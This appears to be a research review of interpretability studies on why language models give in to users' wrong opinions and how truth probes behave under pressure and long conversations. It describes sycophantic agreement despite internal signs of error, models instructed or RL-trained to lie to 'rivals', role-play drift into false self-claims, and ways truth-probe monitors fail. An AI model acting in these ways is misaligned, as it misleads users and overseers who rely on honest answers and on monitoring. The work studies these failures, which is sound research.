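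Chen and colleagues then took the vector at the last position of the plain run and patched it into each of the other runs, one layer at a time. They measured how far this restored the original answer:

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_plain − Δ_target)

Δ is the logit of the plain run's letter minus the logit of the letter that replaced it, and the "target" is the run that receives the patch. If Δ is 4 in the plain run and −4 in the deceptive run, a patch that raises the deceptive run's Δ to −1 has a recovery of 3/8, or 0.375.

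In Llama's label-swapped run, recovery stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. Patching an earlier layer has no effect because the model has not yet retrieved the answer, and later layers then retrieve it from the rearranged options. In the deceptive run, recovery began to rise around layer 12, so something that pushes the model towards B is present at the last position about five layers before the model retrieves any answer. Chen and colleagues call the early step *opinion registration* and the later one *answer retrieval*.

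The logit lens misses the early step because the opinion is not yet in a form the output matrix can decode. At layer 16 of the plain run, the lens gave the correct letter a probability of 0.23 among the four, close to the 0.25 expected by chance.

Another test suggests that before layer 17, the attention heads that carry the user's opinion mostly carry a reference, something like "the option the user named". Chen and colleagues gave the model pairs of unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion, and copied the output of single heads from one question to the other. Copying from a head involved in answer retrieval made the first question's wrong answer much more probable in the second. Copying from a head that carries the opinion had only about a fifth of that effect, probably because the reference means little in a prompt where that option does not appear.

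The layer-19 turn that Wang and colleagues saw is therefore a late consequence of an opinion that arrived several layers earlier.

### Removing the opinion brings the answer back

Patching one head at a time revealed two groups. *Answer retrieval heads*, from layer 17 on, mattered in both the deceptive and the label-swapped run, while *opinion heads*, in the layers before, mattered only in the deceptive run. Probes trained on the heads' outputs showed that the opinion heads encoded the user's answer in the deceptive run and carried little information about the correct one. The retrieval heads encoded the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the deceptive run, so they seem to fetch whichever answer the model is about to give.

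In the selected Llama cases, the model agreed with the user 100% of the time. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads with those from the plain run cut agreement to 13.5%. Setting a single opinion head to zero raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points in the deceptive run and lowered it by at most 6 points in the plain run. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads.

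The right answer returns when the opinion heads are switched off, so the model must still have had the information it needed to find it. This is unsurprising when the opinion comes after the question, as in a version that Chen and colleagues ran on the base model. Later text cannot change what the model has already computed at the question and its options, so the opinion only changes what the retrieval heads fetch.

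The opinion heads also do more than copy a word. Eight of the ten strongest were the same when the questions had no lettered options, when the user disagreed only after the model had answered, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it ("the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen). None of the ten behaved like an induction head, which repeats whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Context heads, by contrast, copy a false capital straight from the prompt.

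### Why "Are you sure?" works differently

Users often push back without proposing an answer. In another experiment, the model answered correctly and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama abandoned its answer for 38.6% of the questions it knew and Mistral for 10.7%. Gemma did so for only 0.8%, too few to analyse.

When the user expressed doubt without naming an answer, only four of Llama's ten strongest heads were the same as when the user named one. This makes sense, because there is no named option to refer to. Several of the other heads strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer after the user's doubt, and patching showed that they helped change the model's answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the correct answer, so the model settles on a different one.

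Here the model represents the right answer while giving it up. But the model has just stated that answer, so the heads could be reading it from the conversation rather than retrieving it from the weights. They may also represent it only as the model's earlier answer, without marking it as true.

### Heads that respond to false statements

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides most of the evidence that models register the error. Pandey compared two kinds of prompt built from trivia questions. In one, a user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?" The other asks whether a statement is true or false. Both kinds included versions with right and wrong answers.

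Pandey averaged each attention head's output at the last token, once over the wrong versions and once over the right versions, and took the length of the difference between the two averages. A head with a large difference responds strongly to whether the claim is right. For each kind of prompt, he then listed the top √N or so of a model's N heads. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads, so each list had 15. The lists had 13 heads in common, when about one would be expected by chance. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads.

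When Pandey set the 13 shared heads in Gemma to zero, the model's agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy on true-or-false questions hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. He concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge, and that a sycophantic model detects the error but agrees anyway.

The overlap is good evidence that models use some of the same machinery to judge a bare statement and a user's claim. Some overlap is expected, since "Am I correct?" is itself a question about truth. Chen and colleagues similarly note that heads found by contrasting right with wrong opinions probably reflect truthfulness rather than the opinion itself. These heads are therefore useful for testing whether the model registers an error, but not for tracing how an opinion enters the model.

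A strong average signal isn't enough to show that the model notices an error and agrees anyway, because the signal could come entirely from prompts where the model corrected the user. Gemma agreed with only 28% of wrong opinions, so if the prompts used to rank the heads were typical, it corrected the user in nearly three quarters of them. The signal would have to appear in the prompts where Gemma agreed.

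The rise from 28% to 81% doesn't settle this either. It shows that a model can become much more deferential without losing its ability to judge statements in other prompts. But if the removed heads carried the model's main signal that a claim is wrong, its true-or-false accuracy should have fallen. Either the model has another way to judge statements, or these heads carry something closer to a push towards "no". Pandey's decoding of the shared direction is compatible with the second explanation. In Gemma, one end favours words such as "neither" and "none", and the other favours "yes" and "agreed". Removing a push towards "no" would also raise agreement with wrong opinions. Checking how often the model agrees with correct opinions would help to tell these explanations apart.

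The effect also varies between models. In Qwen3 8B, setting the shared heads to zero *lowered* agreement by 61 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the outputs of 57 shared heads with their averages made no clear difference, which Pandey attributes to backup routes in larger models. Other interventions did change agreement at that size. For instance, removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement in Llama 3.3 70B by 27 points.

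### The best evidence that a model registers the error

Qwen3 8B nevertheless provides the strongest support for Pandey's conclusion. It agreed with every wrong opinion on held-out prompts, so an average over those prompts could not be dominated by cases where it corrected the user. A probe trained to separate wrong from right opinions in this model also separated false from true statements, with an AUROC of 0.85. If the model agreed as readily on the training prompts, the probe detected a difference between right and wrong claims even though the model agreed with both.

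But Qwen3 8B also scored exactly 50% on the true-or-false questions, both before and after the heads were set to zero. A model that always gives the same answer would get this score on a balanced test. Qwen3 8B resembles the small model that Villuri and colleagues studied, which had the information but a badly placed threshold for saying "no". Whether this counts as "registering the error" depends partly on how the phrase is defined. The signal could still help detect false answers, though the output logits might be just as useful as the probe.

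The probe transferred about equally well in Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, but the AUROC was only 0.61 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Pandey also discusses an earlier result in the other direction, where probes trained on truth transferred poorly to sycophancy in chat models, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.62. He argues that those probes had picked up features specific to their training task, and that using a difference of means avoids this problem.

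Training against sycophancy left the signal largely intact. Pandey trained Mistral 7B to prefer answers that correct the user, which cut its agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 2% but barely changed the transferred probe's AUROC, from 0.844 to 0.836. In Meta's update from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, agreement fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. So how strongly a model distinguishes right from wrong claims does not determine how often it gives in.

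Pandey used the logit lens at every layer to calculate how much more the model favoured the correct response in prompts where it resisted the user than in prompts where it agreed. In Gemma 2 2B, this difference peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 and fell to 8.9 by the final layer. He interprets the peak as a sign that the model works out the correct response and later overrides it, though the evidence for this is less direct than it first appears.

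The difference in scores between prompts where the model resists and prompts where it agrees can't show which response the model leans towards in either group. Suppose that at layer 19 the score is 25 when the model resists and 5 when it agrees. The difference is 20, and the model leans towards the correct response in both groups. With scores of 12 and −8, the difference is also 20, but the model already leans towards the user's response when it agrees. If models always worked out the correct response first and sometimes overrode it later, the two groups should look alike in the middle layers and separate late. A peak in the difference at the middle layers suggests that they have already separated by then.

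### Probes that flip under pressure

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested whether a probe trained without any pressure still predicts the right answer when others insist on a wrong one. They used 400 MMLU questions in history, government and philosophy that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with a probability above 0.8. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict the correct answer's letter from the vector at the last token, and then froze it.

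They applied the frozen probes to prompts with several kinds of pressure. In one, a single user insisted on a wrong answer and claimed to have "no patience for incorrect answers". In others, the prompt contained arguments written by three other language models for the same wrong answer.

The table gives the accuracy of the last layer's probe (chance is 25%) and what Kumarappan and Mujoo call *yield*, the share of questions on which the vector at layer 25 was closer to the typical vector for the wrong answer than to the one for the correct answer. They describe yield as the rate at which the model's answer flips, but they calculate it from activations, not from the answers the model gives.

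| Pressure | Yield | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three unattributed arguments | 35.75% | 63.0% |
| One insistent user | 44.0% | 35.5% |
| Three unattributed arguments, plus a line saying that all three agree | 81.0% | 18.25% |
| Three named models' arguments, plus the same kind of line | 75.75% | 18.75% |
| Named models' arguments placed in the model's own earlier turns | 97.75% | 1.5% |

An accuracy of 1.5% is so far below chance that the probe must have reversed. A single line claiming agreement lowered accuracy from 63% to below chance. But when one of the three named models argued for the correct answer, yield fell from 75.75% to 5.25%.

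With a single insistent user, accuracy stayed above chance, but the signal may still have reversed on some questions. If the readout reversed completely on 65% of the questions and did not change on the other 35%, average accuracy would be 35%, almost exactly what Kumarappan and Mujoo found. Separate figures for the questions on which the model switched to the user's answer would show whether this happened.

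The flips also don't show that the model has come to represent the false answer as true. The probe predicts a letter from the position just after "The correct answer is (", where a readout mostly tracks the output. It shows that the model is no longer forming the correct letter as its answer, as Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also found.

Kumarappan and Mujoo located the change by patching in vectors from the unpressured run. Patching at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, the effect grew from layer 14, and patching at layer 18 or later restored about 97% of the lost probability of the correct answer. Within this range, nearly all of the effect came from attention rather than the feed-forward blocks. Chen and colleagues found similar layers in the same model, although the pressure was different.

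### When the right answer can still be recovered

Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried to undo the effect of the pressure later in the network. At layer 19, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector into many separate features, to reset the 100 features most changed by pressure to their normal values. This lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 21.9 percentage points but raised that of the correct answer by only 3.5. At layer 25, subtracting the average difference between pressured and unpressured vectors lowered the wrong answer's probability by 32.5 points and raised the correct answer's by 10.5. Most of the freed probability went to the other two wrong options.

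Chen and colleagues, by contrast, restored many correct answers by removing opinion heads. The timing may explain the difference. The opinion heads act before layer 17, so removing them can let the retrieval heads fetch the correct answer. By layer 19 the model has already fetched the wrong answer, and weakening it doesn't reveal a correct one. This is an inference, since the two studies used different questions and different kinds of pressure, but it fits the view that the last position never stores the correct answer alongside the wrong one.

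The model's original answer can still return if the model keeps writing. Feng and colleagues used the tuned lens, the trained version of the logit lens, to study written reasoning in three open models. At ten points in the reasoning, they compared the logit of the answer the model gave without a suggestion with the logit of the suggested answer. When the model followed the suggestion in its direct answer but not after reasoning, the logits favoured the suggestion at first and shifted away from it as the model wrote. In other cases, they shifted further towards the suggestion.

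They sorted the cases by final answer, so each curve had to end at that answer. The starting points are more informative because they show that an early lean towards the user does not determine the final answer. The recovery seldom involved an open correction. Most of the reasoning texts that ended up rejecting the user's suggestion neither mentioned it nor gave the suggested option extra attention.

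Reasoning did not always help. Among questions that each model had answered correctly without a suggestion, reasoning lowered Qwen2.5 7B's rate of switching to the user's answer from 38% to 8% but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 8% to 17%.

### Whether training to please people is the cause

A common explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. If people rate agreement highly, the model learns to agree. Kumarappan and Mujoo took four model families and compared base models, which have had no such training, with instruction-tuned versions under three kinds of pressure from other models. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the base model yielded at least as often in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

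Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B were also among the ten strongest in its base version. But the ten heads' average effect more than doubled after tuning, from 0.051 to 0.116, while the retrieval heads' effect did not change. Further training therefore seems to strengthen an existing response to a stated opinion without making models more vulnerable to a panel that agrees. The strengthening fits what Schouten and colleagues suggested after comparing two OLMo models.

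With one insistent user, Llama's yield also varied by the kind of question, from 34% on biology to 44% on the humanities and 65.5% on questions that require calculation. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that the model can check a claim more easily against a stored fact than against an answer it would have to work out. If so, stored facts are relatively hard for a user to override.

### Whether the findings conflict

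Most of the measurements behind the two explanations of sycophancy are compatible, even though the explanations sound incompatible. A model can reject "the capital is Sydney" using only a signal that the claim is false, without having Canberra ready as an answer. The model answers Pandey's prompts with yes or no, so it never has to name the right answer. In the MMLU experiments it has to choose a letter, and the researchers measured whether the right letter was forming just before the answer.

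Both could be true of the same prompt. At layer 14, the last position might hold a reference to the option the user named and a signal that this option is wrong. The logit lens would show neither. If the retrieval heads then used only the reference, the correct letter would never score highest, even though the model's activations encoded the error.

The two halves of this picture are not equally well supported. Three studies of Llama 3.1 8B, using different prompts and methods, all found that under pressure the correct letter fails to form at the last position, and that the change happens between about layers 12 and 19. The evidence that a model registers the error when it gives in comes largely from Qwen3 8B, which has an unusual tendency to agree with everything. Pandey's evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B than for other models. When he ranked heads by patching them one at a time, only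 3 of Llama's top 15 for sycophancy were also in its top 15 for judging statements, which is more than chance would give but fewer than the 10 in Gemma 2 2B and 11 in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

One more measurement in each experiment could help settle the matter. The truth probe in the table is trained on plain statements and then frozen.

| Study | Measurement to add | If the model registers the error | If it does not |
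|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Truth probe on the user's claim, only for known questions on which the model gave in | The claim still scores as false | The claim scores as true, or no differently from a true one |
| Chen and colleagues | A run in which the user's opinion is right, compared with the deceptive run at layers 12 to 16 | Some signal at the last position separates right from wrong opinions | The vectors differ only in which option the user named |
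| Pandey | The shared heads' output, only for prompts that the model answered "Yes" | The heads still separate right from wrong opinions | The difference disappears |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Truth probe in place of the letter probe, read at the end of the false claim | The claim scores as false while the letter probe flips | Both readouts follow the claim |

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the opinion would have to name the answer itself, not just its letter, because "the right answer is B" is neither true nor false until the model has read the options. Also comparing Pandey's heads with the "Yes" and "No" logits would show whether the heads provide any information that the output doesn't.

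A signal that passed these tests might still not affect the model's answer. The description "registers the error and agrees anyway" suggests that the signal normally makes the model less likely to agree, but that something outweighs it. An experimenter could test this by strengthening the signal in prompts where the model gives in. If the model then corrected users who were wrong and still agreed with users who were right, the signal would be about the error. If it began to contradict everyone, the signal would only be a general tendency to disagree.

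## Conversations that reverse what reads as factual

In a longer conversation, the model's own replies, as well as the user's messages, can contradict facts it learned in training, and each reply becomes context for the next. Geng and colleagues define a *belief shift* as any change in a model's stated position or choice of action after context has accumulated. They measured only the model's outward behavior, not its internal representations.

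In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues tracked a readout of truth from models' internal representations through several conversations, mainly in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. After a few exchanges, false answers about the topic of the conversation scored as more factual than true ones, while scores for unrelated facts changed little.

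### Scoring both answers to a question

The experiments use yes-or-no questions, half with "Yes" as the factual answer and half with "No", so that a probe can't do well by favouring one word. The researchers had a language model write questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct. They removed ambiguous questions by hand.

*Generic questions* cover basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). *Topic questions* are about the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

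Every question appears twice as a user's message, once with "Yes" filled in as the model's reply and once with "No". The researchers saved the residual-stream vector at the answer word in each layer. At that position, a probe can also score an answer the model would never choose. They fitted the probe, a logistic regression, on 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing. They did not train it on topic questions or long conversations.

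A *margin score* summarises how well the probe separates the two answers:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score as a logit, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. The sum over all questions in a set is positive when the factual answers score higher overall and negative when the other answers do. The table shows the calculation for two questions with invented scores.

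| Question | Factual answer | Scores before the conversation (factual, non-factual) | Difference | Scores after (factual, non-factual) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | No | +3, −2 | 5 | −1, +2 | −3 |
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | Yes | +2, −1 | 3 | +1, 0 | 1 |
| **Margin** | | | **8** | | **−2** |

The margin turns negative here even though the Canberra question keeps the right order, because the other question changed more. A negative margin therefore doesn't mean every question has reversed. The margin also stays the same when both answers' scores shift equally. Subtracting 4 from all the "before" scores would leave the margin at 8, although every answer would score as non-factual.

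### Opposite day

The first test was a prompt of three turns, each with one user message and one reply. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted reply follows this rule by denying that it is opposite day. In the next two turns, the scripted replies are that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The researchers then scored science questions that they had not used to train the probe.

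With no prompt, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers. The separation shrank greatly after the first turn and reversed after the examples. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts also fell, from 99.0% to 11.8%. A direction fitted to questions about ethics reversed in the same way.

Gemma was trained to answer factually, so in an empty context the factual answer is also the one it treats as called for. A probe fitted there could have learned to track either property. On opposite day the two answers differ, and the probe followed the one that the prompt called for. Lampinen and colleagues therefore did not conclude that Gemma had started to represent falsehoods as true.

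For all the later experiments, they added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, labelled by the real facts. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would misclassify these, so the regression has to find one that works in both settings.

This standard is stricter than the one most truth probes have to meet, but it rules out only one alternative. On opposite day, a model needs the real answer in order to invert it, just as it has to work out a sum before it can add one to it. It doesn't need the real answer when a conversation supplies its own false answers, so a direction can work on opposite day and still fail in such a conversation.

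### Two replayed conversations

The first conversation comes from *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024), which analyzes two long exchanges between Shanahan and Claude 3 Opus. Lampinen and colleagues used part of the exchange on consciousness, which ran to 49 turns and 43,000 words. At the start of that exchange, the user whispers that nobody will see the model's reply if it whispers back, and asks for a story about its situation. Claude answers with a story about "Charlie", an AI that sometimes drops its mask with people it trusts.

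Gemini, another Google model, wrote the second conversation. The model in it starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian religious traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and ends by calling itself a god.

Gemma wrote neither conversation. The researchers changed the model's name to Gemma where necessary, inserted the conversations as though Gemma had taken part, and scored the questions at successive points. In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for topic questions fell from positive to negative. The next table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct.

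| Questions | No context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The readout and the output changed together, so a monitor that compared them would have found little discrepancy. A monitor that interrupted the conversation whenever the probe detected a non-factual statement would have missed the false claims and might have flagged a correction as non-factual.

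The change was also selective. In the toy model, a false sentence lowers confidence in facts about other subjects. Here, Gemma dropped only four percentage points on general facts after a whole conversation of strange claims, so it did not treat everything that followed as unreliable. The identity questions fall in between. Lampinen and colleagues class them as generic, but a conversation in which the model calls itself a god is relevant to whether it is a language model.

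The researchers' method somewhat favours stable results on generic questions. They chose the layer where the probe did best on held-out generic questions, including questions asked after the target conversations, so they would have passed over a layer where generic facts had become unreadable.

### Why chakras are the better test

The question set counts the model's denial of being conscious as factual, but there is no agreed answer to whether it is conscious. Shanahan and Singler see little argument or evidence for taking Claude's claims about its own consciousness seriously, though they say their analysis does not require a firm position. They add that some developers have trained their models to firmly deny consciousness. Gemma's usual "No" may therefore be a trained reply rather than a stored fact. If so, its reversal would show that a conversation can undo a trained way of answering.

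The behavioural result for consciousness is also less clear. The accuracy figures are consistent with Gemma getting 8 of 22 questions right after the conversation. If there were only 22 questions, random guessing would score that low about one time in seven. Gemma's answers about consciousness may have become inconsistent rather than reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues included the chakras conversation because its questions have less ambiguous answers. After the conversation, Gemma got all of them wrong, which guessing does not explain. But even on these questions, it had answered only 77.8% correctly with no context, so for more than a fifth of them it apparently had no correct stored answer for the conversation to override. Computing the margins on only the questions that Gemma first answered correctly would have been a cleaner test.

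Separate scores for factual and non-factual answers show another difference. In the consciousness conversation, all the answers drifted somewhat towards "non-factual", in addition to the reversal. The drift doesn't show up in the margin, but it can't explain the reversal.

The researchers also repeated the analysis with the original probe, which was trained without opposite-day prompts, and got fairly similar results. Training on those prompts was meant to stop the readout from following the model's behaviour, but it made little difference in the two conversations.

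### Layer by layer

After Gemma has read false claims, some layers might still favour the stored fact. Halawi and colleagues found something like this with wrong labels, where accuracy rose through the early layers and fell in later ones. Lampinen and colleagues checked every layer at which a probe could reliably distinguish factual from non-factual answers to generic questions. These layers begin about a third of the way through the network, around layer 24 to 26.

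By the end of each conversation, the reversal appeared at about the same layer where factuality first became readable, and it lasted through the later layers. The curves vary a little from layer to layer, less for chakras than for consciousness, but the conditions stay in the same order. In the terms used for the other cases, the readout moved rather than split.

Two features of the method could hide a split. The probes give no information about the layers before 24, where the stored fact might exist in a form they can't read. They also read the answer word itself, after the conversation and the question, whereas Halawi and colleagues read the position just before the answer. The model may determine which answer fits at that earlier position and represent the result at the answer word.

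### Arguments, stories and self-criticism

The reversal might have happened because another model's words were unusual for Gemma. To check, the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as Gemma's replies allowed. The topic questions still reversed in much the same way.

This is not very surprising, because a transformer's activations depend on the tokens in its context, regardless of who wrote them. But the repeat does show that the effect doesn't require text that Gemma would be unlikely to produce.

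In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the readout began to swing back and forth with the side the model was playing. A gradual build-up of evidence, like the one Bigelow and colleagues describe for repeated examples, would not easily produce this. Each new message should matter less as arguments pile up on both sides, yet a single change of speaker was enough to reverse the readout. However, the side the model has just played is also the side that spoke last, so the swing could come from recency as well as from the role.

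Stories had much less effect. The user asked for a story, and the model's turn contained one written by Gemini and edited by the researchers. The readout for related questions hardly changed after a story about a civilisation hidden inside the sun. It shifted somewhat more after a story about a language model, with the same name as the model under test, that becomes conscious, but still far less than in the conversations. False content in the model's own turn is therefore not enough to reverse the readout.

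Lampinen and colleagues attribute the difference to stories being explicitly fictional. But the stories also take up one exchange instead of many, and they describe characters instead of having the assistant make claims about itself or the world in its own voice. Testing a story told over twenty turns would help to separate these explanations.

The researchers also added a final turn to the chakras conversation, in which the user reveals that the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its replies. In the scripted answer, the model criticises those replies and quotes examples. This raised the margin for chakras questions substantially, but not above chance.

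Unexpectedly, the readout's margin for generic questions got worse after the self-criticism, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The researchers suggest that criticising itself may make the model less confident in whatever it says next.

### Smaller models and other methods

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, with clear reversals by the end of the conversations. The 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change. A small model's readout may stay the same only because the model makes less use of the context, so this result doesn't mean that its representation of facts is more robust.

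The evidence from outside the Gemma family is limited. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversals for both factuality and ethics, with more noise. But it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty context, which is no better than chance. A readout can't reverse if it has no reliable starting point, so the researchers did not run the long conversations on Qwen. Their claim that the changes occur across model families rests on the opposite-day test, which they considered open to a simpler explanation.

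They also tried contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method of Burns and colleagues. A CCS probe fitted afresh can't reveal a reversal, so they reused directions that already classified generic questions correctly in an empty context. They ran the search 100 times at a middle layer and kept the 70 runs with at least 90% accuracy on held-out generic questions.

In an empty context, these directions usually classified the topic questions better than chance. After the conversations, they were often at or below chance, as was the supervised probe. They also often fell below chance on *generic* questions, which the supervised probe still classified correctly. Training without labels made the readout more fragile, even though CCS used the same training questions as the supervised probe.

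In the last experiment, the researchers intervened on the model's activations. They used a different direction, fitted at the token just before the answer to predict whether the factual answer was "Yes". Adding this direction in an empty context made Gemma more inclined to answer "Yes", as intended. After the chakras conversation, adding it made Gemma more inclined to answer "No". After the consciousness conversation, the effect was much the same as in the empty context.

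So an intervention tested on short prompts can backfire later in a conversation, and success in one long conversation does not guarantee success in another. The experiment does not establish that the reversed readouts cause Gemma's false answers, because it used a different direction at a different position from those readouts.

### Role-play as an explanation

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chat model keeps a range of characters consistent with the text so far and narrows that range as the dialogue goes on, rather than committing to a single character at the start.

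Lampinen and colleagues think this description suits their results better than saying that the model has acquired a new belief. On this view, the model represents claims about chakras as factual because the character it is playing would, and its knowledge has not changed in any deeper way. They also suggest that similar changes in representation could underlie the belief shifts that Geng and colleagues observed in models' behavior.

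The argument between two copies of the model is the best evidence for the role-play view, because beliefs that had really changed would not change back with every message. The weak effect of stories and the partial recovery after self-criticism are consistent with this view too. The researchers also cite the similarity between replayed and live conversations, but this is weaker evidence, because any account in which the model responds to its context predicts it.

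A simpler explanation, which doesn't assume the model is playing a character, fits many of the same results. The probe may respond to whether an answer agrees with the assistant's recent replies. A false answer about chakras would then score high because it matches those replies, while an answer about sound in space would keep its usual score because the conversation hadn't covered that subject. Self-criticism would move the scores back toward their usual values because it contradicts the earlier replies.

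If the model is playing a mystic, false answers about topics that never came up, such as astrology or crystal healing, should also begin to read as factual. That shouldn't happen if the model is only staying consistent with what it said earlier. The study's questions were tailored to the conversations, so the results don't show which account is correct.

Other experiments with roles had different results. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that prompting a model to play historical figures changed its answers but had little effect on truth-probe scores. In a closer comparison, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, trained a probe partly on questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer, much like opposite day. Under short prompts for characters such as a flat-earther, the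 probe's AUROC never fell below 0.900 in three models, including Gemma 3 27B. These were single exchanges, so length is an obvious difference, but von Klinski and colleagues also used different questions and probed the end of the reply instead of the word "Yes" or "No".

### What the experiments leave open

Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations because each needs its own set of questions, and they acknowledge that they also covered few concepts besides factuality. The two main conversations are enough to establish that such a reversal happens, but they are too few and, by design, too extreme to show how often it happens in ordinary use.

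A second limit is that the vector is read after the answer, when the word is already in the context, so the readout cannot have caused it. The probe could be detecting the model's assessment of an answer it has just seen, made separately from whatever produces its own answers. The researchers add that asking the question may itself change the role the model is playing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows, with a different task, that a reversed probe does not by itself mean the truth has gone from the activations.

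Finally, they did not establish how the reversal comes about.

### A direction that turns between layers

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) used short prompts to study the mechanism. They told Llama 3.1 8B either to be honest or to lie about true and false statements, with 156 wordings of the instruction to lie. At each layer, they computed a truth direction for each condition as the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

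The directions were roughly parallel in the earlier layers where true and false statements had separated. They began to diverge at about layer 9 of 32 and were nearly opposite by the late layers. The same thing happened when a system prompt told the model to agree with a user who was always wrong. According to Yang and colleagues, the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to suit the instruction.

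The late reversal alone is not very informative. A lying model has to write "False" where an honest one writes "True", so any vector that already reflects the coming answer will reverse. The early agreement is more informative because it indicates that the model sorts statements by their actual truth before the instruction takes effect.

The researchers copied the average outputs of attention heads from the lying runs into the honest run to find which components were responsible. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect on the answer. As the researchers patched more of these heads at once, the answer and the truth direction shifted together, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that the lie and the rotation have a common cause, but do not claim that one causes the other.

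The rotation also appeared when the model had to say whether an object was on the left or the right from another person's point of view, which involves no falsehood, so it is not specific to truth. This supports the suspicion that a reversed truth direction can reflect a change of perspective in the task rather than a change in what the model stores. When the model gave wrong answers because it didn't know the facts, true and false statements separated less well, and there was no comparable rotation.

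Less explicit prompts also produced the effect. When told to play a salesperson who wants to close a sale, but not told to deceive, the model sometimes lied, and the directions again diverged. Under explicit instructions, a simple classifier that followed each run's path through the layers distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. When trained on those runs and tested on the role-play runs, it was 68% accurate. In the failed attempts, the model was instructed to lie but told the truth, and its activations still resembled those of successful lies along one direction, so that direction evidently reflects the instruction rather than the truth of the answer.

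The layer-by-layer results don't clearly show that the chakras result comes from the same process in a longer prompt. Yang and colleagues found a stage at which the stored fact could still be read correctly, but Lampinen and colleagues did not. Gemma may have gone through that stage before layer 24, where Lampinen and colleagues' probes could not yet read anything. Or it may have skipped the stage, because a model that has spent a whole conversation talking about chakras can take its next answer from its earlier replies without first retrieving the fact.

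## A game in which a reversed truth probe did not mean the truth was lost

In a game Jayabahu built, a truth probe scored false answers above true ones on nearly every trial, even though the model had neither stopped representing the truth nor learned to hide it. Another probe, trained on a different set of trials, ranked the answers correctly on every trial using the same activations.

### One trial, three labels

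Each trial's system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the flag's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The user's message also contains a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, with new letters drawn for each trial.

The table shows two trials whose prompts differ only in the word "ally" or "rival".

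| | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (the secret bit) | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter for that answer | K | L |

On another trial K might stand for 0, so a probe can't predict the answer just by predicting a particular letter. Jayabahu also recorded the model's actual answer, which matches the prescribed one unless the model makes a mistake.

Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning. They earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for deceiving a rival, and lost points for deceiving an ally or telling a rival the truth. Others only had an instruction in the system prompt to deceive rivals. The probes were logistic regressions on the vector at the end of the prompt, just before the answer.

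### Why ally trials cannot identify a truth probe

Suppose an experimenter fits a truth probe only on ally trials, where the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would then be fitted to identical vectors with identical labels, so they would be the same probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. Neither more ally trials nor high accuracy on held-out ally trials would show which of the two the probe tracks. Many truth probes are fitted in similar conditions, on contexts in which the model has no reason to say anything false.

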